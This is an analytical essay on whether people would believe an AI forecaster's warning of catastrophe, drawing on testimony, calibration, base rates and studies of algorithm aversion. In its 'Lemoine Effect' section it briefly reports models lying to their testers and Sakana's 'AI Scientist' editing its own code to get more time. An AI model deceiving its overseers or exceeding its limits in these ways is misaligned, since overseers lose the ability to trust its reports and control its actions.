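# Would an AI's warning of catastrophe be believed? Credibility, track records and persuasion

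## What it takes to believe a warning

People now ask AI systems how likely future events are, and one may someday give a sizeable probability to a catastrophe, perhaps one caused by AI. That forecast would be a warning, which is a forecast of serious harm meant to make someone act to prevent or reduce it. Whether people heed a warning depends partly on its source's credibility, meaning how competent and honest listeners think the source is on the subject. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people judge one another's credibility, but it is less clear how well their findings apply to machines. That question matters most when listeners cannot check the forecast themselves.

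Suppose an AI system tells a government there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. The ministers have a two-page summary and several hundred pages of supporting reasoning. Their advisers can follow parts of the reasoning, but no one in the room can check all of it, and waiting to see what happens would defeat the purpose of the warning. This scenario is plausible. SCSP (2025), an American policy group on technology and national security, described growing interest in using AI for early warning, partly because of reports that commercial systems had predicted events leading up to the invasion of Ukraine.

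An AI forecaster is usually a large language model with added research tools that gives probabilities for future events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. A supervising model then looks up whatever they disagree about and produces a single probability, which a statistical step corrects for known biases. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, recounts a trial of a commercial system. In five minutes and for $8, the system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would be halved by 2040, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 5–10%. The best systems probably match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public benchmark,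 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### Competence and honesty

Accepting a claim on someone's word involves two judgements about the speaker. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that a reliable informant must have genuine information and must intend to share it. They call these conditions competence and benevolence, where benevolence means roughly honesty. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, someone who knows a great deal about Japanese prints deserves less trust on the subject while selling one. Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of the other, because listeners can be misinformed by a speaker who is sincere but ignorant or by an expert who lies.

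Sperber and colleagues argue that people guard against misinformation with a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance. This vigilance is compatible with a good deal of trust. They compare it to a crowded street, where pedestrians walk among strangers without fear because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Listeners attend partly to the source and partly to the content, which they test against what they already believe. When a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, Sperber and colleagues expect the mind to make the smallest revision that restores consistency. A minister who has always thought the next five years more or less safe can therefore respond to the AI's 10% by worrying about the catastrophe or by thinking less of the AI, and the second will often be the smaller change.

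Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defends the claim that people's testimony is reliable largely because hearers are on their guard. If that is right, a source that nobody can check is under much less pressure to be honest. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, makes a similar argument about language models. Unlike a human expert, a language model has no reputation at stake, no interests that listeners can weigh, and no lasting penalty for misplaced confidence. Yet training towards what readers like makes its output fluent and confident, which people take for competence. Kubsch is responding to the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who holds that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch replies that people's vigilance may be working properly, but the cues it relies on are no longer connected to what made them informative.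 The argument applies to an anonymous chat answer and to the several hundred pages on the ministers' table, but it applies less well to a named forecasting product, whose maker has a reputation to lose and can publish scores.

Honesty is the harder of the two ideas to apply to a machine. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses a broader notion from social epistemology, "audience-orientation", meaning responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on a source. Forecasts also raise a narrower worry about whether the printed reasoning led to the number. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a coherent chain of reasoning need not be faithful, because these systems can reach conclusions that their earlier steps do not support. The mismatch is especially hard to detect in forecasting because nobody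 yet knows the outcome.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Plato raised the ministers' problem when he had Socrates wonder whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001) takes up the problem in *Experts*, where a novice listens to two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none worth relying on, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman is less pessimistic than the philosopher John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

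An expert's arguments are often the least helpful evidence for a novice deciding whom to believe. Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, which Goldman accepts as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression through polish alone, and telling the difference takes some expertise.

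Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In the ministers' case, the relevant interests are those of whoever built, sells or instructed the system.

Credentials, on Goldman's account, are really a form of agreement, because established authorities grant them to people who have mastered the same methods and accept the same basic facts. And agreement can be worth much less than it seems. A hundred followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. What counts there is the likelihood ratio of the evidence: how much more probable it is if a claim is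 true than if the claim is false. Write H for the claim, X for the fact that one expert believes it, and Y for the fact that a second expert does. The ratio for both together is a product:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

If the second expert is just as likely to side with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the last bracket equals 1 and the second opinion changes nothing. This holds even if the second expert sides with the first only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that opinions which are not independent can still add weight, and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra holds whenever its premise does, so the remaining dispute is about how often real experts are as likely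 to agree with each other's errors as with each other's correct judgments.

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a claim that the novice cannot check today can become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right demonstrates expertise even to people who cannot follow the calculations. Animals may also use track records in a crude way. Sperber and colleagues report that vervet and rhesus monkeys do not act on alarm calls from an individual that has given a run of false ones.

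### Scoring a probability

An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse turns out to be either right or wrong. A forecast that gives an event a 10% chance is harder to check, although many such forecasts can be scored together. Forecasts made in words are harder still to check. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

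One sign of a credible source is calibration, which means that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Even if the source is perfectly calibrated, then, about nine in ten of these warnings will not be followed by the event, and five quiet years would not show that the ministers' AI had been wrong.

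The standard measure of accuracy comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
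|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| 20% | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |
| 70% | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |

The average is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Rounding each forecast to certainty (100%, 0% and 100%) would have scored 0.33, because a single confident mistake adds a full point before averaging. A forecaster who thinks an event 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. At any probability, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to do otherwise. (His original version added the penalties for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.) ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a percentage scale. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always forecasting 50%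 earns 50% on this scale and perfect foresight earns 100%.

Calibration alone is not very useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Good forecasting also needs what Tetlock calls resolution, which is roughly the ability to give rainy days a higher chance of rain than dry ones.

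Calibration does not come naturally either. In a set of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to make the opposite error and hedge towards 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% might get 60%. The final statistical step in their system corrects for this by pushing estimates back towards the extremes. Hedging towards 50% also overstates small probabilities, which can exaggerate a warning of an unlikely event, so the ministers should ask whether their 10% was produced before or after this correction.

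### Why a good alarm can leave danger improbable

Even a source with a fine record does not settle what to believe after a particular warning, because that also depends on the base rate: how often an event of the kind happens, before any specific evidence. A simpler device makes the point. Imagine an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, and suppose that 1% of the situations it monitors are dangerous. It sounds in 90% of the dangerous situations and in 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 situations, 100 are dangerous and set off 90 alarms, while 9,900 are safe and set off 495. So only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, mean real danger. In Bayes' rule:

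P(danger | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The alarm is still strong evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18, and it has raised the probability of danger fifteenfold, though from a very low starting point. Making the alarm catch every danger would raise the probability only to 17%, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. A second alarm with the same error rates would bring it to 77% if its errors were independent of the first one's. A second alarm that copied the first would leave it at 15%, just as the guru's followers add nothing.

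The ministers have a probability rather than an alarm, and a calibrated forecaster's 10% already takes the base rate into account. If they knew that the system was calibrated on questions of this kind, they could adopt its number. Since they do not know that, they have to treat the number as evidence, much as they would an alarm, and ask how often such a system produces such numbers when there is little danger. For a catastrophe without precedent, both the base rate and the rate of false alarms are hard to estimate. Whether a 10% or 15% chance is enough to act on is a separate question, which depends on the drawbacks and benefits of acting.

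### Being believed and deserving belief

Whether the ministers would believe the warning is a separate question from whether they should. Sperber and colleagues make the same distinction in the older debate about testimony, separating the descriptive issue of how people come to accept what others tell them from the normative issue of when such a belief amounts to knowledge. Experiments can show how people respond to a machine's forecast, but whether they respond well depends on how competent and honest the source is, how common the danger is, and what evidence they have about the source or the danger.

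People can believe a warning without good reason, or reject one despite good reason to believe it. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people rated the trustworthiness of strangers from photographs. Those who saw a face for a tenth of a second gave much the same ratings as those who could look as long as they liked, with a correlation of 0.73. This shows how quickly people judge trustworthiness, but not whether their judgments are correct. People could believe an AI forecaster's worthless warning because of its manner alone, and they could reject a warning from an AI with an excellent record because they find the forecast absurd.

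Some philosophers see little gap between how people decide whether to believe what they are told and how they should decide. They reason that people are already fairly vigilant, so their habits are probably sensible and a fair guide to the right standard. That is plausible for talk among neighbours, where mistakes soon come to light and people adjust whom they trust, but much less so for a new kind of source forecasting an event that nobody has seen.

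## Five views on how an AI's warning would be received

Some AI systems already publish estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which a group of leading language models estimates the chances of such events in near real time. According to the Institute, human experts put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A forecast of 10% within five years, like the one the ministers received, would stand out against these estimates.

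Commentators disagree about how people would respond to an AI's warning of catastrophe. Some expect people to ignore it, some expect people to believe it once AI has proved itself, and some worry that people would believe it far too readily. Other writers focus more on how much belief the warning would deserve. One proposal bases belief on reasoning that people can check, and another gives the AI no more weight than a good team of human forecasters. Few of these writers had such a warning in mind, so their arguments need some adapting.

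### People would ignore it

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued pessimistically that governments keep many policies that no expert who has considered them honestly supports. One more opposing expert may therefore change nothing, even if that expert is a machine with a superb record. He added that people already have "geniuses in our pocket", in the form of chatbots, and make little use of them. Every day he sees clever, technically minded people post claims that a moment with a chatbot would have corrected, and some of them build or invest in that same chatbot.

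Alexander then caught himself doing something similar. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. One gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. His political allies had put money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he did not give up on it. He decided that AI forecasters are not good at this kind of question, and noted that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

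His reason may be good, but anyone can use it to reject any unwelcome forecast of an unusual event, and a catastrophe is always unusual. The chatbot example is weaker evidence, because never consulting a chatbot is different from disbelieving it, and the ministers already have the warning.

Earlier warnings could make the ministers' task harder. *The Lemoine Effect* is an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to the essay, every alarm about AI is first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person, and everyone else dismisses it, correctly, given the technology of the day. The public then learns not to take the alarm seriously, so nobody can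 easily raise it again, even when the technology has caught up.

The essay lists some alarms that Yudkowsky and Soares think have already been ignored. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic lied to the researchers testing them. Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" tried to change its own code to get more time for an assignment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these systems were weak and may only have been acting out the part of a rogue AI. But they complain that people used to say such events would count as warning signs, then did nothing when they happened. They argue that science fiction had led everyone to expect a "bright red line", such as a machine announcing that it has feelings, but the actual signs grew more serious so gradually that companies and governments got used to each stage.

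Each dismissal can be reasonable and the resulting habit still dangerous. Take the alarm that sounds in 90% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones. When 1% of situations are dangerous, about 15% of its alarms are real. Suppose that AI improves until 20% of situations are dangerous. The same alarm, with the same error rates, is now right 82% of the time:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.82

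Listeners who formed their opinion of the alarm in the early years will keep treating it as a nuisance. The Lemoine effect also does wider damage than ordinary crying wolf. Monkeys learn to ignore one unreliable caller, but here people learn to ignore a whole subject, so careful forecasters lose credibility because of the mistakes of careless ones. The essay supports this with examples but does not test it. A test would need evidence that people now respond less to a given AI danger than they would have without the early alarms, and how they would have responded is hard to observe.

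The essay gives the example of chatbots that began to claim consciousness. Their developers instructed them to treat the matter as an open question, and the essay quotes both the April 2025 specification for ChatGPT and the instructions that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4. Those instructions may well have been sensible, but they show that a developer can stop a model from making statements about itself that the developer finds embarrassing. A developer could suppress a warning in the same way.

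Anton Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, explains the neglect of warnings differently. He thinks human forecasts of AI progress have been right about a lot but have had little effect on policy, and he compares the forecasters to Laocoön, the Trojan seer who warned against the wooden horse. In his account, some people produce detailed predictions and others draft and promote policies, but almost nobody works out what the predictions imply for political strategy.

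Leicht's examples come from groups that took AI forecasts seriously and still failed to use them. In 2023 AI safety advocates campaigned as if the political situation would not change. They did not plan for the growing economic value of AI, which gave governments new reasons to avoid regulating it. They did not foresee that allying with one party would leave their gains vulnerable to the other, and they lost President Biden's executive order on AI. Some exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility when those harms did not occur. Leicht thinks chances to change AI policy arise suddenly, perhaps after a first serious case of misuse, and soon pass, so only groups that have prepared for a particular turn of events can use them.

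An accurate AI would not fix any of that. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whose job is to think about the future for decision makers, argues more generally that faster, more plentiful and more accurate forecasts will not by themselves become useful to the people who decide. This differs from the neglect Alexander fears, because the ministers might believe the 10% and still have no idea what to do with it.

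### People would believe it once AI had earned it

Astral Codex Ten also makes an optimistic case, starting with reasons a machine might be easier to believe than a person. When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, people complain that nobody could know that so exactly. Alexander expects them to accept the same figure from an AI, because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. Accusations of bias may also be less convincing against an AI. AIs can be politically biased too, but he thinks listeners are quicker to ask whether a human forecaster dislikes the candidate.

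Many Americans know the election forecaster Nate Silver and would pay attention to anyone who had hired him, but he is one person and can't advise everyone. Somebody who hires a team of unknown superforecasters must first explain to colleagues what a superforecaster is. An AI forecaster with a reputation like Silver's could advise everybody at once, and its users would only need to mention its name.

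Alexander adds that an AI forecaster is not trying to win money from the person who consults it. Most people get forecasts of this quality from prediction markets, where people bet on events and some traders profit when a question's small print differs from its apparent meaning. A few have threatened journalists whose reporting would make them lose a bet. An AI has no such stake, although the company that runs it may have other interests.

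None of this would matter much unless the AIs proved right. Alexander says the public lost respect for expertise after experts made a few very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s. A series of very good calls by AIs in the late 2020s and early 2030s might slowly build a habit of relying on their judgment. Low prices should help, because at $8 a question people can ask about events only weeks away and check the answers themselves.

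Forecasting might also give AI systems a way to say unwelcome things. Companies train their chatbots to avoid opinions on controversial subjects because customers quickly notice partisan bias. Alexander places forecasts somewhere between opinion and fact. A company can choose the forecasting method that scores best on questions with known answers, then apply it to a disputed question without having picked the answer itself. A chatbot that isn't allowed to give opinions on AI policy could still tell people how likely a disaster is.

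Alexander does not dwell on one drawback of a shared reputation, which is that a single notorious mistake could lead people to distrust every copy of the system on every subject. He does consider what happens when AIs disagree, whether because a company has biased its product, a government has required a bias, or the training data contained one. He suggests letting the AIs bet against one another and trusting either the one that wins the others' money or the resulting market price. This works better for elections than for catastrophes, since people who bet correctly on a large enough catastrophe may not be able to collect their winnings.

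A more serious problem is that the warning might come before AI forecasters have earned a good reputation. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but he still found it hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. He also conceded that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, so they lack a record of accurate forecasts in the field this warning might concern. He thinks forecasts could gain influence sooner through rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that like explicit probabilities and play a large part in AI safety. They would listen, and could use forecasts in policy work and grant-making. But many of them already worry about AI, so their agreement may not impress a minister who doesn't share that worry.

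### People would believe it too easily

Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, has the opposite fear, that people will trust AI too readily. In his group's experiments, which UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes, people making simulated life-or-death decisions often gave way to a robot whose advice was random. Holbrook thinks this happens because people see AI do extraordinary things in one field and assume it will be just as good in another. He also doubts that the intelligence of these systems includes ethical values or a real awareness of the world. He asks for "a healthy skepticism about AI", applied consistently and especially when lives are at stake.

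An AI's skill at drafting legislation, writing software and summarising scientific papers is poor evidence that it can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. But the inference Holbrook criticises is easy to make when an AI gives a warning, because ministers who have watched it do those tasks will be inclined to trust its view of the next five years.

If overtrust is common, people's acceptance of a warning is not evidence of its quality. For example, if a cabinet would accept two-thirds of sound AI warnings and two-thirds of worthless ones, its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1. An outsider who hears that the cabinet was convinced should not become more worried.

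Who runs the system matters more when people believe it easily. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that people often make predictions in order to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. He quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book about prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An AI company could gain as much from a forecast that reassured governments as from one that frightened them into restricting its rivals.

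People who trust AI too much will also trust an AI's reassurances, and if they are sceptical only of alarming forecasts, they will end up complacent. Holbrook's call for consistent doubt avoids this, as long as people apply it to good news too.

Holbrook and Alexander describe people very differently, mostly because they are describing different situations. Alexander's people on social media had firm opinions and never asked for advice. Holbrook's volunteers had only a fleeting memory of a photograph, and a robot offered its opinion whether they wanted it or not. The ministers are somewhere in between. Like the volunteers, they have received advice on something they cannot check. But they also have settled beliefs about how the world works, and a forecast of catastrophe goes against those beliefs, unlike a remark about a photograph. Laboratory findings of overtrust may therefore overstate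 how readily people would accept an AI's warning of disaster.

### People should trust the reasoning, whatever its source

If people's reactions are unreliable in both directions, one remedy is to make trust depend as little as possible on who or what is speaking. Some people who build AI forecasters favour this. They want reasoning that a reader can check at each step, and they doubt that a track record alone is enough.

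They doubt that a good forecasting record carries over to very different questions. Most public forecasts take a few hours' work at most and concern events that people will soon observe. Forecasting whether AI development will end badly is more like a research project, with many sub-questions, few precedents and a long wait for the answer. A good record on elections is weak support for such a forecast, and weaker still when the whole of society has to agree on a drastic response.

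They also think that AI removes an old obstacle to making forecasts checkable. Human forecasters usually compete for money or prestige, and only accuracy is rewarded, so a rational competitor has no reason to spend time explaining a forecast and may have good reason to keep the explanation secret. An AI has no winnings to protect and its labour is cheap, so its operator can devote as much effort to making a forecast checkable as to making it accurate.

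Legible reasoning should help most with people who have staked a career or an identity on the opposite conclusion. They can dismiss a number by saying that AI isn't good at that sort of question, as Alexander did with the treaty. If the argument were laid out, they would have to say which step is wrong. No reader has to check the whole argument alone. An engineer can examine one step and an economist another, and the ministers can ask both what they found.

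The forecast that respiratory infections had a 7% chance of halving by 2040 shows how far this can go. Astral Codex Ten reproduces the system's explanation, which named four obstacles:

- More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research had failed to stop them.
- The project's own plans put commercial products at least five to seven years away.
- Few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness.
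- The United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall would be hard to demonstrate.

A reader could look into all four in an afternoon, but it is much harder to check why they support an estimate of 7% and not 3% or 15%. Getting from the four to a number takes judgment, and it is the step that matters most to the ministers, because the difference between 1% and 10% might decide whether they act.

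Legible reasoning can also be convincing but bad. Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. He recalls Tetlock's study of political experts, who had excellent credentials but predicted hardly better than chance. Their explanations had presumably sounded convincing, and Tetlock exposed their poor accuracy by scoring their forecasts. This is a reason to consider track records and legible reasoning together. If a system's explanations have come with accurate forecasts, its next explanation deserves a closer reading.

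Harford also wants more than a number because, he argues, much of a forecast's value lies in the work of producing it. Somebody who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting, however good the essay is. Similarly, a good scenario-planning exercise makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together. He cites a finding by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Ministers who are handed a 10% estimate miss these benefits. Working through a legible argument would give them some of the benefits, though fewer than making the forecast themselves.

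### It deserves no more weight than a good human team's

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

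In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor traced his scepticism to his doctoral research at Princeton, where he and Narayanan found serious methodological errors in models said to predict civil wars.

Their argument rests on what they call irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that nobody can remove because the events themselves are partly random. The Brier score gives a sense of it. If an event has a true chance p, and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the expected penalty is

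p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the first term is 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster expects that penalty. A forecaster who says 60% expects a penalty of 0.22. So on a question like this, replacing a decent forecaster with a perfect one improves the score by 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained human teams are already near the limit. Chess is different because a computer can look further ahead than any person by doing enormous amounts of calculation. They argue that forecasting involves fairly simple calculation, and that most of the skill comes from good data and training.

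Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the prediction in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, and answered an objection from Alexander. He had argued that humans evolved on the African savannah without any pressure to get the best possible Brier score. They replied that they had never meant a biological limit, because they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. Progress in AI can therefore improve human forecasting as well as AI forecasting. The irreducible error can also change over time, since better polling makes elections easier to forecast.

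This clarification makes the prediction more reasonable but harder to test. A human team that could copy a chatbot's answer would never fall far behind the chatbot. The original wording allowed only simple automated tools, and the prediction is most informative under that restriction.

They do not withdraw this view in their more recent work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, list four theses about AI and society, none of which concerns forecasting or persuasion. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, to get early warning of its effects. This is a small piece of evidence against the Lemoine effect, because long-standing critics of superintelligence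 forecasts are taking up one of the oldest alarms about AI.

Results so far do not settle whether the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are correct. The response essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* described them as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", which looks premature for forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, though the margin was not statistically significant.

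The two sides disagree more about where AI will stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AIs will go far beyond the best humans. Alexander was answering Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study in which prediction markets on sports and film takings beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%. That small margin might mean the simple models had already captured nearly everything predictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, whereas nothing similar happens in world affairs. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the margin in the sports data.

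He then guesses how good AI might get at forecasting, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. For each row of the table, he takes a past advance and supposes that AI will improve on the best humans by the same amount. The last column gives the average probability that the AI would assign to an event that will happen, when a market of skilled human forecasters gives it a 50% chance.

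| If AI's lead over the best humans matched | AI's final score | AI's forecast where the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| the lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the lead of chess computers over human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander describes some of the inputs as napkin maths, and the numbers are best read as rough guesses, but they do narrow the dispute. Even if he is right that AI will pass human teams, its forecasts might usually differ from theirs by only a few percentage points. That difference can matter a great deal for a rare event, since going from 1% to 5% makes it five times as likely, but his calculation does not cover such events. He also expects a better forecaster to notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic. For a warning,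 that could matter more than forecasting existing questions more accurately.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The company has an obvious interest in that answer, but it also has a specific reason to doubt that AI forecasts add much of their own. Its *Not So Fast* cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If an AI only repeats the market, the ministers would learn nothing from its warning that they couldn't learn from the market price.

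Matching a good human team is still a considerable credential. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the ministers should take the AI's 10% estimate about as seriously as one from a panel of superforecasters. If they are also right about persuasion, the ministers need not fear the AI's several hundred pages of argument more than a skilled lobbyist's.

### Where the views part

Researchers can study several of the questions behind these disagreements. Holbrook and Alexander differ over whether people give a machine's word more or less weight than a human expert's, and the answer may depend on what the machine is telling them. The hope that AI will earn belief assumes that people come to trust a source as they watch its forecasts succeed, and that a record on elections and interest rates is some guide to catastrophes. Those who prefer legible reasoning doubt the second assumption. Their own proposal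 depends on people's ability to resist a persuasive but mistaken argument, so it matters whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion. When the catastrophe would come from AI itself, another question is whether several AI systems that agree are independent sources. Leicht's argument raises the question of whether a government that believed the warning would act on it.

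## How people weigh warnings from machines and from human experts

Psychologists have for decades compared how people respond to advice from machines and other people, though mostly in tasks far less alarming than a forecast of catastrophe. Their two best-known findings, that people abandon a machine too quickly and that they prefer its advice to a person's, seem to conflict. Later work explains much of the conflict. Some recent experiments come closer to the ministers' situation by using disaster warnings, simulated killings or working officials.

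### Losing confidence after a mistake

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. A later analysis of 136 studies found that the formulas' average advantage was 10%. Many professionals kept trusting their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one possible reason, that people forgive a human forecaster's mistakes more easily than a machine's. Algorithm aversion now usually means giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, especially after seeing it err.

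In three of the five studies, participants played a business school admissions officer and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real applicants had gone on to do compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Most of the studies had a practice stage in which some participants saw the results of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of human forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus for accuracy would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. About 2,400 people took part in all.

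The model was more accurate in every study, with human forecasts having 15–29% more error in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Participants who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to choose the model, though 610 of these 741 saw it do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the effect remained statistically significant in three of four studies.

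Confidence ratings point to the same double standard. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, while those who had seen them rated it at about 2.6. Their confidence in human forecasts stayed close to 2.6 whatever they had seen. People also started with expectations that were far too high. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2.

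Even a perfectly calibrated AI forecaster that publishes its record will make many visible mistakes on ordinary questions before it warns of a catastrophe. This is a problem for Scott Alexander's hope that an AI could acquire a reputation like Nate Silver's. Critics mocked Silver's election model until it called all 50 states correctly in 2012, but Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that people would be as enthusiastic about algorithms they had seen make mistakes. A big enough lead in accuracy may still overcome the problem. In a later series of experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller.

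### Preferring a machine that nobody has seen fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a more sensitive measure than a choice between two forecasters. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a second estimate. The weight they gave the advice is the share of the distance towards it that they moved:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

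In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would thus move to 152 for the algorithm and to 149 for the people.

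Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine. Logg and colleagues also found it when people forecast the rankings of pop songs and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. When they asked researchers in the field to predict one of these results, the researchers expected the opposite.

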